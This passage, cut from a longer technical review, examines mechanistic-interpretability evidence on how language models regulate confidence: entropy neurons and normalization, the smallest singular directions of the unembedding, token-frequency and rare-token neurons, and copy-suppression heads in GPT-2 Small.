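| GPT-2 XL | Without normalization | 2.381 | 0.025 |

The paper gives the calibration error of the original GPT-2 Medium as 0.0019, but the confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020, so the correct figure is almost certainly 0.019. If so, the error rose by a factor of about 1.8, not 18.

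The loss of the entropy neurons probably explains only part of this overconfidence. Ablating the top three in the original GPT-2 Medium lowered its entropy by about 0.09, whereas removing the normalization lowered it by 0.33. The model's other entropy neurons could account for some of the difference, but the researchers think the increase in overconfidence is too large for entropy neurons to be the only cause.

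They tested this more directly in GPT-2 Small. Ablating the top three neurons in the fine-tuned control brought its average entropy to about 2.785, the same as in the model without normalization. But the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06, or 2%, so they made different predictions even though they were equally confident on average.

Fine-tuning is another confound. In the control version of GPT-2 Medium, which kept its normalization, ablating the entropy neurons still had a weaker effect than in the original. The researchers suspect that their fine-tuning settings caused this, and note that the effective null space had become slightly smaller. In GPT-2 XL, plain fine-tuning lowered the entropy by 0.038, while fine-tuning with removal of the normalization lowered it by only 0.015. A drop in entropy relative to the original model therefore can't be attributed to the missing normalization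 without a comparison with the control. The rise in calibration error is better evidence, because in GPT-2 XL it occurred only when the normalization was removed, though it was small (from 0.022 to 0.025).

GPT-2 XL may also differ from the smaller models in the direction of the effect, but the paper's wording leaves this unclear. According to the paper, ablating the top three entropy neurons made the original GPT-2 XL more confident "rather than" less, unlike in the smaller models. The wording is probably a slip, because ablation also made GPT-2 Medium more confident by lowering its entropy.

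Normalization also limits confidence without special neurons. It gives the residual stream a roughly constant length before the unembedding, which caps how large any logit can get. Without it, an unusually long residual stream produces unusually large logits. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without normalization had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original model, although the median losses were nearly the same. Three of the 10,000 documents caused the whole difference in the averages. They contained tabs and other control characters that were missing from the fine-tuning text, and the loss at some tokens reached the millions.

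Finally, the researchers removed every normalization step in the network, not only the last, which changed how the earlier layers worked. In GPT-2 Medium, for instance, the residual stream at the first token is normally almost ten times as long as at other positions, and this difference largely disappeared. The first token also became an attention sink for 45% of heads instead of 55%. Removing only the final normalization would give a cleaner test of how much the entropy neurons contribute to calibration.

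### Do the smallest singular directions matter?

The account also assumes that entropy neurons write to directions that have little direct influence on the prediction. Stolfo and colleagues identified these directions by their small singular values, which measure how far a change along each direction moves the logits. But a small change in the logits can change the probabilities a lot if it affects the right tokens.

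Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, distinguishes two ways to measure a change in the residual stream. The logit distance is how far the change moves the logits. The prediction change is the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities. Let $\delta_k$ be the change in the logit of token $k$, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. After removing any shift that all the logits share, the logit distance is

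$$D = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{j<k}(\delta_j - \delta_k)^2$$

and for small changes the prediction change is approximately

$$K \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j<k} p_j\,p_k\,(\delta_j - \delta_k)^2$$

Both formulas sum the squared change in the difference between two tokens' logits over pairs of tokens. The logit distance weights every pair equally. GPT-2's vocabulary has more than a billion pairs, and nearly all of them include a token with no realistic chance of coming next. The prediction change weights each pair by the product of the two tokens' probabilities, so it depends almost entirely on the few plausible tokens.

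Suppose a model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of 0.5 each after "She poured the milk into the" (an example adapted from Xu). Raising the logit of "cup" by 0.5 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.5 gives a logit distance of 0.5. The probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27, and the prediction change is 0.12. If the same change is made to two tokens with probabilities of one in a million, the logit distance is again 0.5, but the prediction hardly changes.

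Researchers find entropy neurons with two measures, LogitVar and $\rho$, which are both related to logit distance. LogitVar weights every token in the vocabulary equally, and so do the singular values that $\rho$ depends on. A neuron could therefore appear to have little direct effect on the logits by both measures and still change which of the two leading tokens ranks first.

Xu tested whether this happens in ten base models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and two Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open models built for research. Each model read 1,536 128-token web documents and predicted the next token. Xu sorted the singular directions of the unembedding by singular value and divided them into twenty equal bands, so the bottom band held the 5% with the smallest values. Xu then mean-ablated the whole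 bottom band, rather than a single neuron, by replacing the part of the residual stream that lay in that band with its average over 512 of the documents, and measured the effect on the other 1,024.

For comparison, Xu did the same in eight random subspaces, each with as many directions as the bottom band, and rescaled each random change to the same length as the change in the bottom band. The normalization scale stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment measured only the direct effect of the residual stream on the logits.

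In all ten models, the change in the bottom band moved the logits less than random changes did, because its singular values are small. But its effects on the prediction and the loss were several times as large. It replaced the model's top token in 25 to 48% of documents, compared with 10 to 29% for random changes, and raised the loss by 0.17 to 1.23, depending on the model. Per unit of logit distance, it changed the prediction 12 to 38 times as much as random changes did. Over most of the spectrum, the effect per unit of logit distance was within about a factor of two of the effect of random changes, and it rose steeply only in the last few bands.

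This happens because plausible tokens differ from one another along these directions much more than the vocabulary as a whole does. Xu took the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two most likely tokens in each document and measured how much of its squared length lay in the bottom band. The share was several times the 5% expected for a random direction. Much of this excess is shared by common tokens in general. When Xu drew random pairs weighted by the tokens' average probability, their share was 7 to 11 times that of pairs drawn evenly from the vocabulary. The share for the two most likely tokens was 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the weighted pairs.

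Xu also paired documents so that the model's top prediction for the second was its second choice for the first, then replaced the bottom-band part of the first document's residual stream with that of the second. In nine of the ten models, this moved the prediction for the first document towards the model's original second choice more than random swaps of the same length did. The effect in Qwen3-8B was in the same direction but too uncertain to count.

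But the effect is uneven across documents. The bottom band changed the prediction more than random changes did in only 47 to 68% of them. The median document showed almost no extra loss, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the total. In nine models, removing the top band raised the loss at least as much as removing the bottom one, because the top band moves the logits much further. So the smallest directions matter more than their singular values suggest, but they aren't the most important ones.

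### What this means for entropy neurons

Xu's result makes "null space" a misleading name for the bottom 5% of directions, but it doesn't refute the account of entropy neurons, for several reasons.

Xu's band is much wider than the subspace that defines entropy neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B it contains 205 directions, compared with the 40 that Stolfo and colleagues used for LLaMA2 7B, whose residual stream is the same size. The singular values in Xu's bands were typically a little more than half the average size, not close to zero. In most of the models they declined smoothly, without the sudden drop that Stolfo and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small.

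That difference matters because a direction can have an effect out of all proportion to its singular value and still have a negligible effect. If the stream moves a distance $\varepsilon$ along direction $i$, the prediction change is approximately

$$K \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\,\sigma_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(a_i)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the singular value, $a_i$ is the pattern of logit changes along that direction, and the variance weights each token by its probability. Xu's finding is that the variance is unusually large for the smallest directions. But the singular value enters as a square. If it is a hundredth of the typical size, a variance 38 times the typical one still leaves the prediction change at 0.4% of what a typical direction would produce.

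The two Qwen models provide some evidence on this point because their bottom bands include directions with singular values very close to zero, two in Qwen3-8B and three in Qwen3-1.7B. These directions carried about 40% of the squared length of the change that Xu made, but contributed little to its effect on the prediction. When Xu left them out and compared the rest of the band with random changes of the same length, the ratio of the prediction changes rose from 3.5 to 7.7 in Qwen3-8B and from 4.1 to 8.5 in Qwen3-1.7B. Directions this close to null do seem to have almost no direct effect. The residual stream also varies surprisingly widely along these two or three directions, given that the unembedding barely amplifies them. Entropy neurons could be responsible, but Xu didn't examine individual neurons, and other components may write there too.

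Xu also did not test GPT-2, where the evidence for entropy neurons is strongest. Stolfo and colleagues measured the direct effect as a change in loss, which already accounts for each token's probability. If an entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small shifted probability between two leading candidates, this would have shown up as a direct effect. Mistakes are more likely in studies that identify entropy neurons from their weights and never ablate them.

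Xu got similar results after repeating the experiment with the normalization scale free to change. In tests on web text, code and chat models, the bottom band's effect on predictions, relative to that of random changes, was at most 1.21 times its value with a fixed scale. So the direct route matters most for the band as a whole. Normalization matters most for entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, because they write to the few directions in the band where the direct route is weakest.

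Earlier layers also use the smallest singular directions. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studied these directions in LLaMA-2 models. As Xu describes the experiments, Cancedda removed the bottom 5% of directions from the residual stream after one layer at a time and compared the loss with the loss from removing random subspaces of the same size. Cancedda concluded that within the network these directions mainly support attention sinks. But removing them after the final layers, when no later attention could be affected, also raised the loss more than removing a random subspace did. That agrees with Xu's result, although Cancedda didn't match the lengths of the changes.

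Attention sinks suggest another reason why a model might keep directions that the unembedding barely amplifies. Earlier layers can use these directions to pass on information that isn't meant to affect the next-token prediction. Training may therefore have produced the effective null space for several reasons, so its existence alone isn't evidence of a calibration mechanism.

### Differences between models

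The share of the effect that passes through normalization varies widely between models. Stolfo and colleagues repeated their comparison of total and direct effects in several models, each time defining the effective null space as roughly the bottom 1% of singular directions. The normalization scale accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect on the loss in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B.

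The type of normalization can't be the whole explanation. GPT-2 and Pythia both use LayerNorm but fall into different groups, while LLaMA2 7B uses RMSNorm and resembles GPT-2. Model size doesn't separate the groups either, since GPT-2 Small has fewer parameters than the Pythia models in the comparison and LLaMA2 7B has more.

In Pythia and Gemma, more than half of the effect of these neurons is therefore direct. It is still reasonable to call them entropy neurons if they change the entropy and leave the ranking of tokens mostly intact, but normalization is not the main reason they affect the loss. Xu found that the bottom 5% of directions in the Pythia models help to decide between the leading candidates, so the direct effect could come from neurons writing to those directions and shifting probability between the candidates. Ablating Pythia's entropy neurons with the scale fixed and recording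 which tokens gain probability would test this.

Stolfo and colleagues suspected that dropout might explain some of the variation. Dropout sets random entries of a network's internal vectors to zero during training, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. The researchers reasoned that this encourages a model to store the same information in several places. Some directions in the residual stream then become redundant, and the unembedding doesn't have to use them.

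To test this, Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training used dropout on the residual stream. The unembedding of the version with dropout had generally lower singular values, and the gap was widest for the ten or so smallest. Dropout thus seems to enlarge the effective null space, at least in this model. They inferred that entropy neurons should be more common in models trained with dropout. But they compared only the unembeddings of a single pair of small models, and didn't show that the version with dropout had more entropy neurons or that these had stronger effects. Cancedda's work also suggests that a larger null space might serve attention sinks rather than entropy neurons.

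All of these tests used models with at most about eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Entropy neurons occur in several model families, but because those families vary, normalization may not play the same role in much larger models.

### Before and after post-training

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* concluded that entropy neurons can't explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models, because post-training left these neurons almost unchanged. At least eight of the ten neurons selected in each model were the same before and after.

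| Base model | Post-trained version | Neurons in common (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | Instruct | 9 |
| Mistral-7B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 8 |
| Llama-2-7B | Instruct | 9 |

The researchers also calculated the ratio of each shared neuron's weight norm to the logarithm of its LogitVar. On average, this ratio changed by less than 1% of its typical value in the Llama 3.1 and Mistral models and by about 2% in Llama 2.

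The experiments on GPT-2 show why the conclusion about confidence doesn't follow from the weights. The original GPT-2 Medium, the fine-tuned control and the version without normalization had the same top entropy neurons, with similarly large weights and low LogitVar. Yet ablating those neurons had a clear effect in the original, a weaker one in the control and none in the version without normalization. Plain fine-tuning for 500 steps weakened the neurons' effect without changing which ones ranked highest, and post-training could do the same. The overlap does make it unlikely that post-training creates a new set of entropy neurons or removes the old one.

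### Calibration elsewhere in the network

Entropy neurons sit in the last layer, but the information a model needs for good calibration may build up much earlier. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) cites *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) as showing that calibration information evolves across layers. If so, a test of the last layer alone can't fully explain how a model regulates its confidence.

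Joshi and colleagues also removed the smallest 5 to 15% of singular values and, according to Xu, found that accuracy on their tasks was largely unchanged. This seems to conflict with Xu's own result that a mean ablation of the bottom 5% lowered next-token accuracy by between 3 and 20 percentage points, but the two results use different measures. Choosing the right answer to a task may be easier than predicting the exact next token of a web page, and a model can keep its top answer while that answer's probability changes. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of a confidence mechanism, because an ideal entropy neuron would change the model's probabilities without affecting accuracy at all.

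Miao and colleagues found further evidence that calibration doesn't depend on a few isolated parts of a model. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model into features, selected 300 that were often active and correlated with errors in the model's stated probabilities, and removed them one at a time. On multiple-choice questions, removing a feature changed the expected calibration error by only 0.0125 percentage points on average. Steering the model with the 128 most beneficial features together made calibration slightly worse.

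A small neural network that took all the activations at a given layer as input did much better. Miao and colleagues trained it to predict how far the model's probability for each answer was from the truth, then used its output to correct the probabilities. This roughly halved the calibration error on average across three 7-billion-parameter models. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, the model they examined layer by layer, the network worked best in layers 17 to 21 of about 30.

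An entropy neuron can correct overconfidence only if its input contains some information about when the model is likely to be wrong. In these models that information was present well before the last layer, although it was spread over many features and needed a trained network to extract it. The experiment didn't involve entropy neurons, so it doesn't show whether they use this information, and the features that a sparse autoencoder finds may not correspond to single neurons.

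## How to find token-frequency neurons and read their sign

### Why word frequencies make a good fallback

Entropy neurons make a prediction less confident by flattening it. Flattening it completely would give every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which is a poor guess even for a model that has learned nothing from the context, because "the" is far more common than "zeugma". Token-frequency neurons can instead move the prediction towards the overall frequencies of tokens, which is a better guess.

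If a model had to make the same prediction in every context, the unigram distribution would give it the lowest average loss, because without context the true distribution of next tokens is how often each token occurs. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues, 2022) compares this to predicting the next word in a language one doesn't know.

Models learn this guess early in training. At that stage, Meister and colleagues' translation models came close to the unigram distribution, whatever the context. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found the same in four language models, which later moved away from it as they learned to use context. Trained networks may also return to such a guess. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often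 drift towards a constant, which is often close to the best prediction possible without any input.

Stolfo and colleagues looked for this fallback in Pythia 410M, a 24-layer model. They chose it because its training text, The Pile, was public, which let them count how often each token occurs. On 10,000 tokens, they compared the entropy of the model's prediction with the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f \,\|\, q)$, where $f$ is the unigram distribution and $q$ is the prediction. The two were negatively correlated, so the model's uncertain predictions tended to be closer to the unigram distribution than its confident ones were.

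This correlation is only weak evidence that the model uses word frequencies. A confident prediction gives almost no probability to most tokens, so it is far from any broad distribution, including the unigram distribution. Flattening the prediction would also bring it closer to the unigram distribution, and some entropy neurons do change this distance considerably. A neuron that uses word frequencies should also move the logits in a particular direction.

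### The frequency direction and its ablation test

To get this direction, Stolfo and colleagues take the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtract the average over the vocabulary:

$$v_k = \log f_k - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_j \log f_j$$

The vector $v$ has one entry per token, positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones. It is a direction in logit space, unlike the effective null space, which is a set of directions in the residual stream. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, and subtracting the average ensures that such a shift has no component along $v$.

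Adding $\alpha v$ to the logits multiplies the odds between tokens $j$ and $k$ by

$$\left(\frac{f_j}{f_k}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If one token is 100 times as common as another, adding 0.1 times the frequency direction multiplies the odds in favour of the common token by $100^{0.1}$, or about 1.58. If the two were equally likely before, the common one now gets 61% of their combined probability. Subtracting the same amount would give the rare one 61% instead.

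The test for a token-frequency neuron starts with the same mean ablation as the test for entropy neurons. Let $l$ be the intact model's logits and $l^{-i}$ the logits after ablating neuron $i$. The next step restores the component along $v$ to its original size and leaves the rest of the change in place:

$$\tilde{l}^{\,-i} = l^{-i} + \frac{l \cdot v - l^{-i} \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

The total effect has the same definition as for entropy neurons, but the direct effect now uses the restored logits:

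$$\mathrm{DE}_{\mathrm{freq}}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathcal{L}(l) - \mathcal{L}(\tilde{l}^{\,-i})\bigr|$$

The neuron's score, $1 - \mathrm{DE}_{\mathrm{freq}}/\mathrm{TE}$, is close to 1 when most of its influence runs through the frequency direction.

In an invented vocabulary of three tokens, A is ten times as common as B, and B is ten times as common as C.

| Token | Entry in $v$ | Intact logit | Logit after ablation | Logit after restoring |
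|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.30 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| C | −2.30 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The ablation lowers the logit of the common token and raises that of the rare one, so the intact neuron promotes common tokens. If A comes next, the ablation raises the loss from 0.41 to 0.59. Restoring the frequency component lowers it to 0.43. The total effect on this prediction is 0.178, the direct effect is 0.025, and the score is 0.86.

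A neuron that hardly affects the model can still score high, so Stolfo and colleagues also measured how much each ablation changed the distance from the unigram distribution. In the last layer of Pythia 410M, they found neurons that stood out on both measures, and some of these changed the distance about as much as some entropy neurons did. When they restored the frequency component for five selected neurons, the effect of ablation on the loss fell substantially.

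An entropy neuron can also get a positive score on this test without favouring common or rare tokens. This is because the normalization scale can change during the ablation, which rescales the logits and so their component along $v$. Repeating the test with the scale fixed would show how much of the effect comes from the neuron's own output.

Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small also have neurons with substantial scores of about 0.6. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so the researchers estimated its token frequencies from 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public imitation of that text. In Pythia 1B, these neurons changed the distance from the unigram distribution about as much as entropy neurons did. In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons had a much larger effect than token-frequency neurons, so these are probably less important there.

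Both models also have neurons with strongly negative scores. Their effect on the loss grows when the frequency component can't change, because the two parts of the effect oppose each other. For example, if a neuron's frequency component raises the loss by 0.03 and the rest of its output lowers it by 0.05, the total effect is a reduction of 0.02, the direct effect is a reduction of 0.05, and the score is −1.5. The score is therefore not strictly a share of the effect, and such a neuron may have a strong effect through the frequency direction even though it fails the test.

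### Neuron 23.417 suppresses common tokens

The token-frequency neuron that Stolfo and colleagues examined most closely is 23.417, in the last layer of Pythia 410M. They ablated it on ordinary text and looked at the tokens that the model had correctly ranked first. Without the neuron, these predictions generally had lower entropy and were further from the unigram distribution, and their loss fell. The intact neuron therefore makes the model less confident and moves its output towards the unigram distribution, which raises the loss when the model is right.

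The output weights of such a neuron point against the frequency direction, so it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, the opposite of what one would expect. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model predicts common tokens more often, on average, than their frequencies justify, so bringing its predictions closer to those frequencies requires making common tokens less likely.

The slope of the distance makes this condition exact. Adding a small amount $\alpha$ of the frequency direction changes the distance at the rate

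$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f \,\|\, q_\alpha)\Big|_{\alpha=0} = \sum_k q_k v_k - \sum_k f_k v_k$$

The first sum is the average log frequency of the tokens the model predicts, and the second is the average log frequency of tokens in general (both with the same constant subtracted). Suppressing common tokens moves the prediction towards the unigram distribution if the first sum is larger, and away from it if the second is larger.

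But the first sum can be larger in a particular context without any mistake by the model. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of all text and the model gives it a probability of 95% after a certain phrase. This prediction heavily favours a common token, but it may be correct. Neuron 23.417 could be most active in contexts like this one, which would explain its sign without a general bias towards common tokens.

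Two features of the experiment make this alternative more plausible. The comparison covers only correct predictions, and a model probably gets common tokens right more often than rare ones. The researchers also took the token frequencies from The Pile but ran the ablations on C4. The Pile contains a lot of computer code and scientific text, so everyday English words may be more common in C4. A model that predicted C4 perfectly could appear to over-predict those words.

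### Do models over-predict common tokens?

A result from another Pythia model seems at first to support the explanation. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) counted how often Pythia 12B ranked each token first across 50,000 Wikipedia passages. On logarithmic scales, these counts rose with corpus frequency at a slope of 1.35. A slope above 1 means common tokens were the top prediction more often than their frequency would suggest.

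Counting top predictions exaggerates the bias, though. Suppose "the" has a 40% chance of coming next in every context and twenty other words have a 3% chance each. A perfectly calibrated model would rank "the" first every time, although it comes next only 40% of the time. Finding out whether a model over-predicts a token requires averaging the probability it gives that token.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, averaged GPT-2's full predicted distributions over 5,000 sequences and compared the result with the corpus frequencies. The KL divergence was only 0.14 in each of the four model sizes, which suggests that any general bias is small. The divergence doesn't show whether the remaining error favours common or rare tokens, and Pythia may differ.

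Training should also remove such a bias. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, points out that if a model has an adjustable constant for each token's logit, training can settle only when the model's average prediction matches the token frequencies. GPT-2 has no such constants, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that the shift $\beta$ in its final normalization partly serves the same purpose. Removing the shift from GPT-2 Small raised the divergence from 0.14 to 0.83, because the model then gave too little probability to common tokens. In the two largest versions, the divergence rose only to 0.17, so those models must encode most of the frequency information elsewhere.

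Kar's main result is an exception to this rule. Adam, the method most developers use to train language models, divides each update by a running estimate of the size of recent gradients. When a rare token occurs, it gets a large upward push, but its occurrence also raises the estimate, which weakens the push. The small downward pushes between occurrences are weakened less, because the estimate has shrunk again by then. In a simplified version of Adam, with a common setting and evenly spaced occurrences, the predicted probability of a token that occurs once every 20 training steps settles slightly below 80% of its true frequency. For a token that occurs once every 100 steps, it settles below 25%. Random spacing makes the bias at such long gaps even larger.

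This would leave common tokens with too much probability, as the explanation of neuron 23.417 requires. But the bias depends on the number of tokens per training step. With a batch of 4,096 tokens, it becomes large for tokens rarer than about one in 80,000. Large training runs use batches of millions of tokens, and with two million the threshold falls to about one in 40 million. The effect therefore probably explains little of the behaviour of a neuron that acts across the vocabulary.

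The over-prediction may instead exist only inside the network, before the last adjustments. Macocco and colleagues found that 36 of the 5,120 entries in Pythia 12B's final vector have extreme values on most inputs. These entries constantly push the model towards common tokens. Even when the model correctly favours a word like "States", they raise the logit of "the" by about 5, which the other entries must outweigh. Setting the 36 entries to zero lowered accuracy from 43% to 34% and increased the number of different tokens the model predicted from 7,504 to 11,116.

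A neuron that suppresses common tokens would counteract this push. Macocco and colleagues suggest that their outlier dimensions and the token-frequency neurons could be aspects of one mechanism, but didn't test this. Only five of their eight models clearly used outlier dimensions in this way, so the sign of a token-frequency neuron may well differ between models. One can check the sign by multiplying the neuron's output weights by the unembedding and taking the dot product of the result with $v$.

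### The rare-token neurons of 2025

A neuron that suppresses common tokens necessarily raises the probability of rare ones. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) looked for the last-layer neurons that matter most for predicting rare tokens. They mean-ablated each neuron and measured the average absolute change in loss on the rare tokens in a sample of 25,088 C4 tokens.

They then ranked the neurons by this change. Over part of the ranking, influence fell with rank according to a power law, but the top neurons had more influence than the power law predicted. They called this group a plateau and its members rare-token neurons. Some of these neurons boost rare tokens and others suppress them. The same team revised the method in *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), and Liu alone published a shorter study, *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025).

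| | *Emergent Specialization* | *Distributed Specialization* | *No Clustering, No Routing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | Below the 50th percentile of frequency, correctly spelled English words only | Below the 15th percentile, without the very rarest | Below the 50th percentile in the main text, under 100 occurrences in the appendix |
| Size of the plateau | 1.7% of neurons in Pythia 410M | About 1% | Top 15 to 20 neurons |
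| Plateau for common tokens | Not tested | None | None |

The definition of a rare token changed each time, and the size of the group changed with it. Liu and colleagues report that the overall pattern holds at several thresholds, but they excluded the rarest tokens because these behaved inconsistently.

The claim that rare-token neurons work together has weaker support than the first paper suggests. Liu and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.41 between the activations of these neurons, compared with 0.03 for random ones. Yet the average correlations in their five models never exceed 0.052, and in GPT-2 Small the boosting neurons are no more correlated than random neurons (0.017 for both). Because cosine similarity doesn't subtract each neuron's mean activation, as correlation does, two neurons that are usually active can have a high cosine similarity even if their activations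 don't rise and fall together.

The later papers tested whether the neurons form a separate module. Liu and colleagues found somewhat more clustering among them than among random neurons, but the difference was significant in only one of five models. Liu found no significant difference in two models. Ablating any single attention head had little effect on the neurons, but ablating all the heads in a layer reduced their activation by 42 to 50%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) therefore describes them as coordinated but scattered through the shared network.

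These neurons probably overlap with token-frequency neurons, but none of the three papers applied the frequency-direction test or compared its neurons with those of Stolfo and colleagues. The selection method can't show whether the two groups are the same, because it gives a high score to any neuron that changes the loss on rare tokens, including token-frequency neurons. For example, if a token is a thousand times rarer than the tokens the model predicts, shifting the logits by 0.1 of the frequency direction changes the rare token's loss by roughly 0.7.

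Entropy neurons will often score highly as well. In the earlier three-token example of an entropy neuron, the loss changed by 0.07 when the most likely token came next and by 0.73 when the least likely one came next. Rare tokens are usually unlikely, so the same neuron would seem to affect rare tokens much more than common ones. The lack of a plateau for common tokens therefore doesn't prove that the neurons specialize in rare words. Running both of Stolfo and colleagues' tests on the plateau neurons would show how many belong to each kind.

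### Why closeness to the unigram distribution isn't calibration

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* describes both entropy neurons and token-frequency neurons as having a calibration function. Much of the evidence on token-frequency neurons concerns distance from the unigram distribution, which Stolfo and colleagues themselves call a rough proxy for confidence.

The distance between a model's predictions and the unigram distribution can't alone show whether the model is calibrated. A model that always predicted the unigram distribution would be calibrated but useless, and a perfect model would also be calibrated even though most of its predictions would be far from that distribution.

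Moving closer can also make a good prediction worse. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of all text but follows "of" 30% of the time, and the model correctly gives it 30% after "of". A neuron that lowers this to 25% brings the prediction closer to the unigram distribution and raises the average loss. The slope of the loss along the frequency direction shows why:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]\Big|_{\alpha=0} = \sum_k q_k v_k - \sum_k p_k v_k$$

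This is the slope of the distance with the unigram distribution $f$ replaced by $p$, the true next-token distribution in that context. Suppressing common tokens lowers the loss only if the model assigns them more probability than they have under $p$.

Matching the frequencies on average isn't enough either. For example, two equally common contexts might each be followed by either token A or token B. A follows the first context 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, but the model predicts 99% and 1%. Its average prediction for A is 50%, which matches A's overall frequency, yet it is overconfident in both contexts. An entropy neuron could correct this by flattening both predictions, but a token-frequency neuron couldn't, because A and B are equally common and the frequency direction is zero for both.

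Showing that a token-frequency neuron improves calibration requires ablating it and measuring the signed change in average loss, or the expected calibration error, over correct and incorrect predictions together. The results for neuron 23.417 on ordinary text cover only correct predictions, where lowering confidence is bound to increase the loss.

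## How to establish what an anti-copying head does

Entropy neurons and token-frequency neurons act on the whole vocabulary, while anti-copying heads target particular tokens. Researchers noticed these heads because they seemed to make a model's predictions worse.

### Heads that push against the right answer

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name. It averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

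To find the heads responsible, they ran the model on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names and copied one head's output from that run into the original one. They let the change reach the logits without passing through any later heads, a technique they call path patching. The swap lowered the logit difference considerably for three heads, called "name mover heads", which attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. The swap raised the logit difference for heads 10.7 and 11.10, so these heads normally lower the right answer's logit relative to the wrong one's.

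Wang and colleagues then checked whether the two heads do the opposite of copying. They passed names through each head's output weights with the sign of the weights flipped, and counted how often the name was among the five tokens the result promoted most. This happened 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. They speculated that the heads hedge the model's predictions. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) recovered both heads with an automated search. An earlier automated method, ACDC, had missed them.

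Olsson and colleagues had described heads with a similar effect on repeated sequences. Like induction heads, these attend to the token that followed the current one earlier in the sequence, but they lower its logit instead of raising it. McDougall and colleagues suspected that the two observations had the same cause, so they scored the heads of several models on both the name task and repeated random tokens. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated. Head 10.7 (L10H7 in their notation, head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero) scored highest on each. Random tokens contain no names or grammar, so the head can't be specific to sentences about Mary and John.

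### From a prediction of "love" to its suppression

McDougall and colleagues attribute both observations to copy suppression. In the prompt "All's fair in love and", head L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love", which the model has already predicted as the next token, and lowers its logit.

The two parts of an attention head correspond to two matrices. If $x_D$ is the normalized residual stream at the destination ("and") and $x_S$ the one at a source (such as "love"), the attention weights $A_{DS}$ and the head's output $h_D$ are

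$$A_{DS} = \mathrm{softmax}_S\bigl(x_D^{\top} W_{QK}\,x_S\bigr), \qquad h_D = \sum_S A_{DS}\,W_{OV}\,x_S$$

leaving out biases and a constant scaling factor. $W_{QK}$ determines where the head attends, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it adds as a result. Copy suppression makes a separate prediction about each matrix.

Before testing these, McDougall and colleagues studied what the head does on ordinary web text by ablating it and sampling from the 5% of tokens where it had helped the model most. These tokens accounted for half of the head's total benefit. A case counted as copy suppression if it met three conditions. The context had to contain one of the model's ten most likely tokens just before the head, according to the logit lens. That token had to be one of the two that the head attended to most, and one of the ten whose logits the head lowered most. 80% of the sampled cases met all three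 conditions. In one of them, the text read "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", and the model was about to repeat "Adobe" in place of "passwords".

This sample contains only cases where the head helped a lot, so it can't show what the head does the rest of the time. Examining the head's weights avoids this problem, because they are the same for every text.

### What the head adds when it attends to a token

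Most of L10H7's effect on the loss goes straight to the logits rather than through later layers, so the researchers could study its output by multiplying it by the unembedding. To represent each source token, they used the output of the first MLP, which later parts of GPT-2 Small seem to rely on more than the original embedding. Subtracting the original embedding from the residual stream after that MLP slightly lowered the model's average loss, from 3.047 to 3.044.

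With $e_t$ for this vector and $u_k$ for the row of the unembedding that belongs to token $k$, the quantity of interest is

$$O_{kt} = u_k \cdot W_{OV}\,e_t$$

The entry $O_{tk}$ is the amount that the head adds to the logit of token $k$ when it attends only to token $t$, ignoring the final normalization. If the head suppresses the tokens it attends to, the diagonal entries $O_{tt}$ should be strongly negative. For example, attending to "love" should lower the logit of "love" more than that of almost any other token.

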